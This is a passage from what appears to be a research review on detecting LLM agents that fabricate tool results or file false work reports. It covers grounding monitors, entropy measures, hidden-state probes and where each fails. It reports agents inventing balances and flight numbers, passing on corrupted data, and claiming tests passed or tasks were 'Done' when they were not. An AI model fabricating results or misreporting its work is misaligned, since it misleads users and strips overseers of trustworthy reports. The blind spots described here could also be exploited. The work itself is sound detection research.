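The figure for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault left the output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. That is true of the averages, but the fault explains only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so neither reliably predicts which runs will contain fabrication.

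Visible errors led to more fabrication here than in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, where agents almost never answered dishonestly after an error status. The tasks here are longer, which may explain the difference. After an error, an agent can try another approach and make a mistake there, and any wrong value counts as a fabrication.

#### Silent ingestion

In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it.

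Agents fabricated less often when they retried a visibly failing call more times, which counts against the alternative explanation that they invent answers under pressure after repeated retries have failed. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried such a call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often would have helped.

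A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it refused access. An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

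### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues first tried a monitor that used a second language model to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones. The model was judging whether answers were correct without any way to verify them, so the team moved most of the checking into code.

The new monitor applies four checks to the final answer:

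1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and searches for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears, it vetoes the answer.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and tries again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the answer is a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the retrieved rows and vetoes a mismatch. This happens before the grounding check can issue a veto, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
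4. **Drift.** A language model examines the remaining answers, but only to decide whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

After a veto, the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken veto doesn't have to result in a wrong answer. An invented balance of $4,182.30 would fail the first check if the account tool had returned only "#Zx!!". But an answer that combined the invented balance with a genuine figure could pass, because the check requires only one match.

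| Outcome | No monitor | First three checks | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full monitor removed more than a third of the fabrications and raised the share of correct answers by about 11 percentage points. Part of this gain came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, which reviewed each step once an error had appeared and could advise the agent up to five times per run. The two Llama agents gained the most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for the smaller and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The recomputation was sometimes based on a misreading of the task and blocked correct answers, so a better version might improve the results further.

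A grounding check can fail if it extracts values badly. One layer of Gurram's monitor withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because it treated list numbering and fragments of dates as values. The labels marking answers as right or wrong came from a crude text comparison that Gurram considers unreliable, but the extraction problem is real. A useful check needs to recognise amounts, dates and names separately.

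### Answers that match the record and are still wrong

The monitor helped least with partial data. The full version lowered fabrication there from 38.3% to 32.1%, but with only the first three checks the rate was 40.7%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted, because it responds only to errors and a truncated table doesn't produce one. Acting earlier would not have solved the problem, because recomputing the total from the same truncated rows would also give $32,000.

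Bad values that a model relays from a tool cause the same difficulty. A grounding check would pass a string such as "#Zx!!" or "[REDACTED]" because it appears in the tool's output. An operator could add rules that reject such strings, or require the status line that Sethi and colleagues propose, but both measures depend on recognising bad content, which a comparison with the log does not do.

Uncertainty signals would often miss these cases too, since ten samples would probably all add up the same rows or copy the same string.

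Sampling could help when an agent detects the problem only some of the time. If eight samples contain the total and two contain a warning that rows are missing, semantic entropy is 0.50. Agents do seem to detect problems in some runs. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another study in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%. A detector would have to sample the reasoning as well as the final sentence, because if the reasoning were fixed, every sample would start after the point where the agent might have detected the gap.

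### Claims in free text

A report is easiest to check against the execution record when it contains a number, a file name or a command. Coding agents also write that a bug is fixed or that a feature works, and no single log entry is enough to confirm or refute such a claim.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) tried to match claims with actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. They decided 45.2% of the claims with simple rules, such as searching the log for a file name, and used a language model to judge most of the rest. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they found support in the log for 36% of the claims, while the model had found support for 67%. They disagreed with the model on 44 claims, and in 37 of those the model had accepted a claim that they rejected. They draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

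Some false claims in that collection would still be easy to catch. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only read and searched files during the session. A program that looked for a test command would have found none.

A stronger model with better instructions does much better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each with the log of the preceding work, using a taxonomy of common reporting errors as a guide. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The same model caught 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when given only a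 one-sentence request to find them.

These results cover only claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the log. In a separate set of 395 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported, the records did not show what had gone wrong in 56. Some disagreements also depend on how much proof a checker requires. One agent said that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, but the human annotators accepted it.

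Many of the claims also involve errors other than fabricated tool results. Among the admitted claims whose errors Yang and colleagues could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside genuine actions. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The log contained every fact needed to expose the error, but finding it required understanding what the user had asked for. A check that relies on a language model for that judgement is no longer a simple lookup and can itself be wrong.

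Checkers could reduce their work by concentrating on claims of success. In part of *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the log, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the log. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. A checker could detect that mismatch by comparing file hashes, without having to judge the code.

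Uncertainty could help a person decide which claims to check first among those that can't be verified or refuted from the log. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed silent audio on one component without having isolated the cause. If the agent were asked several more times, it might name different components, which would be a useful warning. Sampling would add nothing for a claim like "All changes are in place" if the agent repeated it every time, as it easily could.

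### When the reader has no log

The company that runs an agent can log its tool calls, but users often see only the final message. A forum post, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, describes Qwen3 32B giving Apple's share price as $193.67 when it had no tools. The post advises developers to check claims of tool use against the call logs, which someone reading the answer in a chat window usually cannot do. The experiment had only 6 to 14 trials per condition, too few to show much about how common the behaviour is.

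Even researchers sometimes lack the full log. Of the 33,583 runs that Gurram rescored, 12,673 had records of only the final answer and the number of steps. Among runs that Gurram could score both ways, 49.4% passed when only the answer was checked, and 41.5% passed the full check. Some answers had the right values even though the agent had not made the right calls.

An outside auditor could ask the company for its records, but *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that these can contain sensitive material and need restrictions on access and storage. Signed receipts would let the auditor detect later changes to the records, but would not prove that the company's software had recorded every tool call.

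Uncertainty signals also require access that people without the log may lack. A probe reads hidden states, which outsiders rarely have. A detector that samples a report with the tool's reply held fixed needs the context containing that reply, and anyone with that context can check the report directly. A user can still ask the same question twice and compare the answers. This works poorly for a share price, since a genuine price also changes, but better for a past account balance or the result of a finished test run, which should stay the same.

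## Does a fabricated result still look uncertain when the detector reads it?

A detector that samples an agent's reports several times can expose an invented result only if the agent invents it again for each sample. If the result was already in the context when sampling began, the agent can copy it, and the detector will score samples that agree.

### Three points of measurement

Suppose an agent calls an account tool and gets back "#Zx!!". It writes "The current balance is $4,182.30" in its working notes, and ten steps later it sends the user a summary with this balance. A detector could measure the agent's uncertainty before or while the agent writes the balance in its notes, or later, when it writes the summary.

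Before the agent writes the balance, the context contains the tool's reply but no amount. Samples drawn at this point can include both honest reports of the failure and invented amounts. In the earlier example of six honest reports and four different balances, semantic entropy was 1.23.

While the agent is writing, the start of the sentence limits what can follow. If the detector samples from "The current balance is $" onwards, the model is unlikely to report a failure, so all ten samples would probably contain amounts. If the amounts all differ, semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. The uncertainty shrinks with every digit. After "$4,182." only the cents are undecided, which leaves 100 possible amounts.

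By the time the agent writes the summary, it only has to copy the balance from its notes. If it does so 98% of the time and otherwise says the balance is unavailable, the entropy is 0.10, and all ten samples agree in about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰). An agent copying a genuine balance from a tool's output could produce the same numbers.

The chain rule for entropy shows where the uncertainty went. If *V* is the invented value and *M* is the meaning of the later summary, then

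*H*(*V*, *M*) = *H*(*V*) + *H*(*M* | *V*)

A detector that samples only the summary holds *V* fixed at $4,182.30, so it measures the uncertainty in *M* given that one value. That uncertainty is close to zero however large *H*(*V*) was.

Models may also stand by an earlier claim that they could recognise as wrong. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model defended its own false claim in later sentences, although it could identify the claim as false in isolation. This resembles o3's defence of its supposed prime number, and it suggests that a detector should remove the invented value from the context before querying the model again.

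An invented value can enter the context before the user sees anything. A reasoning model may settle on a value in its private reasoning, so sampling only the visible answer would be too late to detect the uncertainty. The flight-booking agent wrote invented flight numbers into a calendar before it reported to the user. If it had later looked up the calendar entries, the numbers would have come back as a genuine tool result, and a grounding check that searched the tool outputs would have accepted them.

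To sample early enough, a program can search the transcript for the value's first appearance, cut the text just before it and sample from there. For an account balance, though, the search alone would show that no tool had returned the amount, so sampling would add little. Sampling is more useful for totals and averages, because even a total the agent really calculated appears first in the agent's own text. A calculated total should come out the same in every sample, while an invented one should vary.

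### What each kind of fabrication should look like

The table gives the expected semantic entropy for four kinds of fabrication. The entries are reasoned predictions, not measurements, and assume that the agent fabricates in nearly every sample.

| Fabricated result | Before the agent writes it | While the agent writes it | In a later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account balance that no tool returned | High: nothing in the context determines the amount | High at first, then lower with each digit | Low: the agent copies the amount |
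| "All tests pass" when no tests ran | Low: one outcome is much likelier than the others | Low: after "All tests", the next word is nearly certain | Low: the agent repeats the claim |
| "#Zx!!" passed on as the balance | Low: the agent can copy the string from the tool's reply | Low: the first characters determine the rest | Low: the context now contains the string twice |
| A total of $32,000 from half the rows of a sales table | Low: the same rows give the same total | Low: the arithmetic determines the digits | Low: the agent copies the total |

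If these predictions are right, sampling can catch only one of the four kinds, and only if it happens early enough.

No published study appears to have measured any of the twelve cells directly, and the indirect evidence is uneven. The question-answering tests by Farquhar and colleagues give some support to the high entry for an unwritten balance, since wrong answers varied more than right ones when the model had no source. The low entries for "All tests pass" have weaker support. Simhi and colleagues found that models can be certain and wrong, but they tested trivia. Sethi and colleagues show that agents pass on corrupted values, and Kaynar and colleagues document the truncated sales table as their main example of silent ingestion. Neither of these two studies measured entropy. The evidence for the later reports comes from the work on defended claims and measurements of a different kind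 of entropy.

The low entries in the first column could also be wrong, because an agent might fabricate only some of the time. With redacted payloads, the model that Sethi and colleagues tested was dishonest in 45.3% of its responses. It might always be dishonest on 45.3% of the items and always honest on the rest, in which case semantic entropy would be about 0 for every item, assuming that equivalent responses fall into one group. Or it might have a 45.3% chance of being dishonest on each item, which would give an entropy of 0.69 with one honest group and one dishonest group. The published rates fit both explanations because the main test ran each item only once per prompt. If the second explanation is closer to the truth, sampling before the report would catch many values that the agent merely passed on.

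High entropy at this point doesn't always mean that a fabrication is coming. After a failed call, an honest agent might reasonably retry, try another tool or report the problem. Lin and colleagues note that entropy over an agent's actions can reflect this kind of harmless variety. They also point out that actions are harder to group than sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on what they do in the task. For example, a detector would have to decide whether querying a backup database is equivalent to repeating the original query.

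### What happens to entropy during agent runs

Studies of running agents mostly measure token entropy, the uncertainty about the next token at one position in the text:

*H*ₜ = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* given everything before it. Token entropy requires no extra samples but, unlike semantic entropy, also includes uncertainty about wording.

Averaging token entropy over a passage can also hide an invented value. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens. One is an invented digit with ten equally likely values, and the other 19 have an entropy of 0.05 nats each. The average is only 0.16 nats. If the variations in wording don't affect the meaning, the semantic entropy of the sentence is 2.30 nats.

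In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured token entropy before and after agents received tool output. They ran Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT on competition mathematics and difficult science and general questions, using several open-source agent programs. Entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long runs with wrong answers also had low average entropy throughout, including runs without tools.

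This would be expected if text already in the context makes later text more predictable, even when the earlier text is false. But the runs were labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. A wrong answer may come from faulty reasoning about a genuine tool result, so the finding doesn't show how entropy behaves after a fabrication. Long runs could also have low average entropy because they contain many predictable tokens.

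The measure probably understates some of the uncertainty, because Zhou and colleagues recorded only the most likely candidates for each token and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If the next digit of an invented balance had ten equally likely values and the software recorded five of them, the measured entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61, instead of ln 10, or 2.30.

#### Reasoning and action point in opposite directions

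Entropy can also fall within a single step, as the agent moves from thinking to acting. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, examined 500 runs in which Qwen3-Coder-480B tried to fix real software issues. They used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to compute a probability for each token of the agent's text. The small model's entropy was high while the agent reasoned and dropped sharply when the agent began to write a tool call.

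Tool calls that later failed had higher entropy than successful calls during the reasoning, but lower entropy during the call itself. A detector that used only the call's entropy and treated high values as a warning would tend to rank the failing calls as safer. Averaging the two phases makes the opposite signals partly cancel. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues with tests, computing the features separately for the reasoning and the call raised AUROC for predicting failed calls from 0.71 to 0.76.

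This fits the idea that a detector should measure uncertainty before the agent commits itself, but the rigid syntax of tool calls probably accounts for part of the drop. The labels also record whether a call ran without an error, not whether the agent fabricated a result. A clean call whose output the agent later misreports would count as a success, and a claim about a call that never happened would not be in the data.

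The draft model could still be useful for catching invented values as the agent writes them. Grotov and Malykh also compute the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability:

*s*ₜ = −ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*_{<t})

where *q* is the draft model's probability for token *y*ₜ, given the task *x* and the earlier text. If each digit were a separate token with ten equally likely values, the six digits of $4,182.30 would have a total surprisal of 6 ln 10, or 13.8. Digits copied from a tool's output would have a surprisal near 0. This needs only the text of the transcript, so it would work for proprietary agents, and Grotov and Malykh did test their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a later report, however, the draft model would see the earlier amount too, and the repeated digits would no longer be surprising.

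Blocking calls that are predicted to fail can reduce an agent's execution errors without helping it solve more issues. When Grotov and Malykh blocked such calls and had the agent plan again, execution errors on SWE-bench Verified fell from 21% to 15%, but the share of issues solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. Each figure comes from a single run.

#### Adding signs of trouble that entropy misses

If low entropy can accompany failure, a detector needs other evidence. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine token surprisal with three signs of trouble in a conversation: the agent repeats itself, a tool's result doesn't match the call, or the user's reply doesn't match what the agent has just said. The mismatch scores compare embeddings of the two texts. The risk at each step is the largest of the four signals after weighting:

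*r*ₜ = max(*U*ₜ, α*D*_repeat, β*D*_tool, γ*D*_user)

The score for the whole run is a weighted average of the highest step risk and the mean risk of the highest-risk steps. This prevents many ordinary steps from hiding a risky one. In a run of 40 steps, one with a risk of 2.30 and the others with 0.05, the plain average is 0.11. If the method uses the top tenth of the steps and weights both parts equally, the score is 1.46.

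Tayebati and colleagues compared semantic entropy with TRACER on τ²-bench, in which an agent and a simulated customer handle airline, retail and telecom requests. Across three models and the three domains, semantic entropy predicted failed tasks with an AUROC between 0.533 and 0.686, while TRACER's AUROC was between 0.673 and 0.809. TRACER scored higher in all nine combinations of model and domain. The comparison may disadvantage semantic entropy, because the agents ran at temperature 0, where repeated samples barely differ.

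TRACER also gave earlier warnings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, its score crossed the alarm threshold within the first fifth of the conversation in 97.3% of failed tasks, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy. These percentages cover only failed tasks, so they don't show how often the same thresholds raised false alarms.

It is less clear that TRACER would detect a fabricated tool result. Its surprisal term leaves out purely numeric tokens, which make up most of an invented balance. Its tool mismatch formula compares a tool call with its result, although Tayebati and colleagues describe it as comparing the tool's feedback with the agent's later statements, which would bear directly on fabrication. The formula might flag "#Zx!!" as a strange reply to a balance query, whether or not the agent reported it honestly. A truncated sales table would look much like a complete one, and if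 the agent never called a tool, there would be no result to compare.

Failed tasks are also an imperfect substitute for fabrications, because most failures in Advani's customer service conversations did not end with a false claim of success.

### Confidence over a whole run

TRACER's scoring rule reflects a general problem with adding up uncertainty over many steps. The combined score for a run can be wrong even if the agent is well calibrated at every step, meaning, for example, that it succeeds in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%.

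Lin and colleagues show the problem with a run of two steps, both of which must succeed. A single toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives 1/4 for the whole run. If both steps succeed on heads, the true probability is 1/2. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0. In general, for steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ,

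*P*(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The confidence at each step contains no information about ρ. The result also depends on what counts as success at a step. If an agent invents a balance and then copies it accurately into a summary, the copying itself has succeeded. High confidence in that step is justified, but it is no reason to trust the balance. Averaging confidence over the run would still count it as evidence that the run is reliable.

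Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents' stated confidence is informative in practice. At each step, the agent gave a probability that it would eventually succeed. They compared these probabilities with a simple model that predicted success from the step number alone. In the table, AUROC measures how well each method ranks steps from successful runs above steps from failed runs. The last two columns give the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence.

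| Agent and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

On HotpotQA, where the agent looked up passages to answer questions, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, a simulated household with up to 50 steps per task, the step number ranked runs far better. Successful runs there tend to finish early, so a run that reaches a high step number is more likely to fail. Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed.

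Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, did better in that its stated confidence ranked its HotpotQA runs more accurately than the step number did, and this difference held after the correction. But it was overconfident from the start, by about 0.25 at early steps and 0.61 at late ones, although the late figure is based on only 13 measurements.

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on. This is consistent with agents accepting their own earlier text as true, but part of the effect arises because late steps come disproportionately from failing runs, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to reflect this.

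Stated confidence also gave little warning at the moment of an error. The ALFWorld software identified the first action that moved an agent further from its goal. At that action, the two agents stated an average confidence of about 0.85 that the action was right. For Llama, other figures in the study imply that this was close to its usual level. This is indirect evidence about fabrication, because the errors were wrong moves in a simulated house rather than invented results, and stated confidence is a different measure from semantic entropy.

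### Resampling labelled fabrications

A direct test would take runs with labelled fabrications and sample from all three points. The annotated runs from Kaynar and colleagues are a good starting place. About 360 of the 2,100 runs with an assigned fault ended in fabrication. The same four agents completed another 360 runs without faults, which could supply honest reports for comparison. A researcher would first sort the fabrications by kind, because some are ordinary mistakes made with genuine data. Real coding sessions, like those Yang and colleagues labelled, could supply false claims that tests had passed.

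For each fabrication, the researcher would cut the transcript just before the sentence with the false result, partway through that sentence, and just before a later report. If the run has no later report, the researcher could ask the agent for a summary instead. Ten samples from each point would require about 10,800 continuations for the 360 fabrications and the same number for the honest runs. Sampling partway through a sentence requires an interface that accepts the start of an answer, which is always possible with an open model. If a sample makes another tool call, the call can run in a fresh copy of the test environment so that repeated actions do no harm.

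The existing runs allow a rough check of whether fabricated values vary between runs. Kaynar and colleagues ran each combination of agent, task and fault three times, which gives 700 sets of three. Where two or more runs in a set ended in fabrication, a researcher could compare the false values. This check would understate the variation because the agents ran at a low temperature of 0.2. The runs also start from the beginning of the task, so they may differ before the fault occurs.

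The full test should report AUROC separately for each kind of fabrication at each sampling point, comparing fabricated results with honest ones from the same point. If AUROC is high for invented balances before the agent writes them but near 0.5 in later reports, operators need to sample earlier. If AUROC is near 0.5 for false claims that tests passed even before the agent writes them, earlier sampling won't help with those, and a detector would need another way to recognise a fabrication that the model repeats every time.

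## Can hidden states separate a confident fabrication from a true report?

A label-trained probe, which learns from examples marked true or fabricated, could catch a fabrication that the model repeats in every sample, which a semantic entropy probe cannot do. This works only if something in the hidden states separates the fabrication from a true report.

### What the labels change

Both kinds of probe can use the same hidden state *h* and the same formula, σ(*w* · *h* + *b*). They differ only in what the developer trains them to predict:

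| What happened | Semantic entropy of ten samples | Label for a semantic entropy probe | Label for a label-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests ran, and every sample says they passed | 0 | Low | True |
| No tests ran, and every sample says they passed | 0 | Low | Fabricated |
| No tests ran, and every sample gives a different count | 2.30 | High | Fabricated |
| The tests timed out, and honest reports fall into groups of six and four | 0.67 | Depends on the threshold | True |

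The hidden states in the first two rows must differ somewhere, because the model computes them from its whole context and only one context contains test output. Using hidden states to detect fabrication depends on whether a simple classifier can find that difference and whether it also appears in other tasks.

Fabricated tool results may be easier to detect than wrong answers to trivia questions, because the transcript shows that no tool returned the result. The truncated sales table is a harder case because the agent's total of $32,000 agrees with everything in its context. A probe could catch the error only if the hidden states reflected that rows were missing.

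Labeling examples takes the most work in training a probe. For tool results, an operator could get many of the labels from the execution record, for example by marking "All tests pass" as fabricated whenever no test run came before it.

### Invented names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. They had models write detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

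The labels contain some errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of them. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The probe gives each token a score *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Training minimises

(1 − ω) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, max_{i in s} *p*ᵢ)

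where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The first sum runs over tokens and counts those inside an entity ten times as heavily as the rest. The second runs over entities. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis moves from every token to the most telling one. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last digits may be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable components to the model. It detects more but can change what the model writes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC values were:

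| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data included nothing from HealthBench or MATH, so what the probes learned carried over to other subjects. Their advantage over semantic entropy was less consistent in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the linear probe scored 0.845 on MATH and semantic entropy scored 0.852.

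Even the better probe would miss many invented entities if false alarms were kept to a tolerable rate. On LongFact, at a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe found 65% of the invented entities and the LoRA probe found 72%. The team also used the probes to stop a model mid-answer when a score rose too high. When this reduced errors substantially, it also lost about half of the correct answers.

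An invented flight number looks much like an invented citation, so a probe of this kind might catch one as the agent writes it. But Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on facts that a web search can check, and did not target statements that contradict supplied text. They cite CH-Wang and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to detect such contradictions in tasks such as summarising documents. Obeso and colleagues also don't separate inventions that the model would repeat across samples from those that would vary, so the higher AUROC alone doesn't show that probes catch the cases sampling misses.

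### Wrong answers on which every sample agrees

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested this separately on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which ask for a calculation based on an excerpt from a company filing. For each question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0 and up to eight more at temperature 0.7. The first answer counted as confident if all eight others matched it.

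Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. A detector that grouped answers by the same matching rule would give every confident answer a semantic entropy of 0, so its AUROC on this set would be 0.5.

Wang trained a logistic regression on right and wrong answers. It used the hidden states from two-thirds of the way up the model, averaged over all the tokens of the answer, including the written reasoning. The comparison included token log-probabilities and P(True), the method that asks a model whether its own answer is true. Among the confident answers, the AUROC values were:

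| Model | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information about an error even when all the samples agree. It is consistent with *HACK*, in which probes trained on labels did only slightly worse on errors made with certainty than on errors in general.

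The effect is modest, however. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions. The text evidently contains some clues, such as the type of question, so 0.625 is a fairer baseline than 0.5, and Llama's 0.701 is not far above it.

The probe run before the model answered did nearly as well as the probe run on the answer itself. Both may therefore partly be detecting that a question is hard for the model, rather than that a particular answer is wrong.

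The probe's ranking was still useful for choosing which answers to review. Among the 5% of Qwen's confident answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious, 79% were wrong, compared with about 23% of all its confident answers. Reviewing that 5% would find 17% of the confident errors.

These errors differ from fabricated tool results because the model had real figures to work from, whereas an agent that invents a balance has none. In the most common kind, the model used the right figures but applied the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake.

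#### When the context is false

A model may also be confidently wrong because something in its context is false, as when an agent relays a corrupted value. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote the passages that accompany questions in HotpotQA and Natural Questions to make them misleading. They sampled 15 answers to each question with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one, using three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

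They measured uncertainty from the *K* highest logits at each token, *a*₁ to *a*_K:

EU = *K* / Σₖ (*a*ₖ + 1)

Higher logits give a lower uncertainty score. On questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage, a misleading passage could make it answer wrongly most of the time. Its uncertainty stayed low or fell, although it should have risen when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. A tool value that the model relays probably has the same effect, and the model usually has no stored knowledge to contradict that value.

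Zhou and colleagues then trained probes on right and wrong answers, and the probes mostly beat the uncertainty scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the best probe reached 0.794 and the best uncertainty score 0.642. On TriviaQA, the lead was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all three models. But these comparisons used ordinary questions without the misleading passages, so they don't show whether a probe can detect an error caused by false context.

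### Errors in tool calls

Several studies have trained probes on agents' tool calls and shown that hidden states contain information about errors during tool use. However, their labels describe the call, and a fabricated result appears in the agent's report of what the tool returned.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* marks a call as hallucinated if its function name or arguments differ from those of a reference call. Its definition also includes "tool bypass", in which a model writes the output itself instead of calling the tool. Tool bypass is one way to fabricate a tool result, but the study combines all error types into one label, so its scores don't show how many bypasses the classifier caught. The classifier also needs the hidden states of the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket, which are all missing from a response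 without a call.

The study's classifier found 53% of the bad calls for gpt-oss-20b and 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, while a method that compares three sampled calls found 79% and 73%. The classifier found more only for the Qwen model, at 62% against about 45%, and just 34% of its flags there were correct. The study reports higher recall (the share of bad calls found) for the classifier than for sampling, but its recall figures for the classifier are averages over good and bad calls.

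Sampling did much worse in a later comparison that drew on the same dataset of function calls and shares several authors with that study. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that agreement among five samples predicted errors at close to chance for four of the five models they tested it on. Probes on hidden states reached AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.97 across seven models. The two studies used different criteria for wrong calls, which may explain part of the conflict.

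The fifth model, Gemma 4 2B, made confident errors. Its wrong calls agreed across samples more than its right ones did, so a detector that treated disagreement as a warning would have had an AUROC of 0.18. The probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.967.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* sorts bad tool calls into six types, including invented tool names, missing parameters and plausible but wrong values. On function-calling tasks with 750 examples per model, most of its probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.80 at most layers. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher on average than probes on models with about 8 billion, and probes worked best at the middle to late layers.

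The study also trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others. Many still scored above 0.75, and scores were higher for the larger models. This suggests that the probes had learned something more general than the signs of one type of error. But each test set had only 225 calls, and the analysis kept only models that were right more than 80% of the time, so no probe was tested on more than about 45 errors.

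### False reports in AgentDecept

The most direct evidence comes from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which labelled what agents told their users. Its benchmark has 477 variants of 257 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps, such as returning an online purchase or splitting a bill. Each variant adds a source of pressure: an order from someone in authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a sponsor's preference, a corrupted tool or file, a user's mistaken premise, or a limit on queries. An honest response is always possible.

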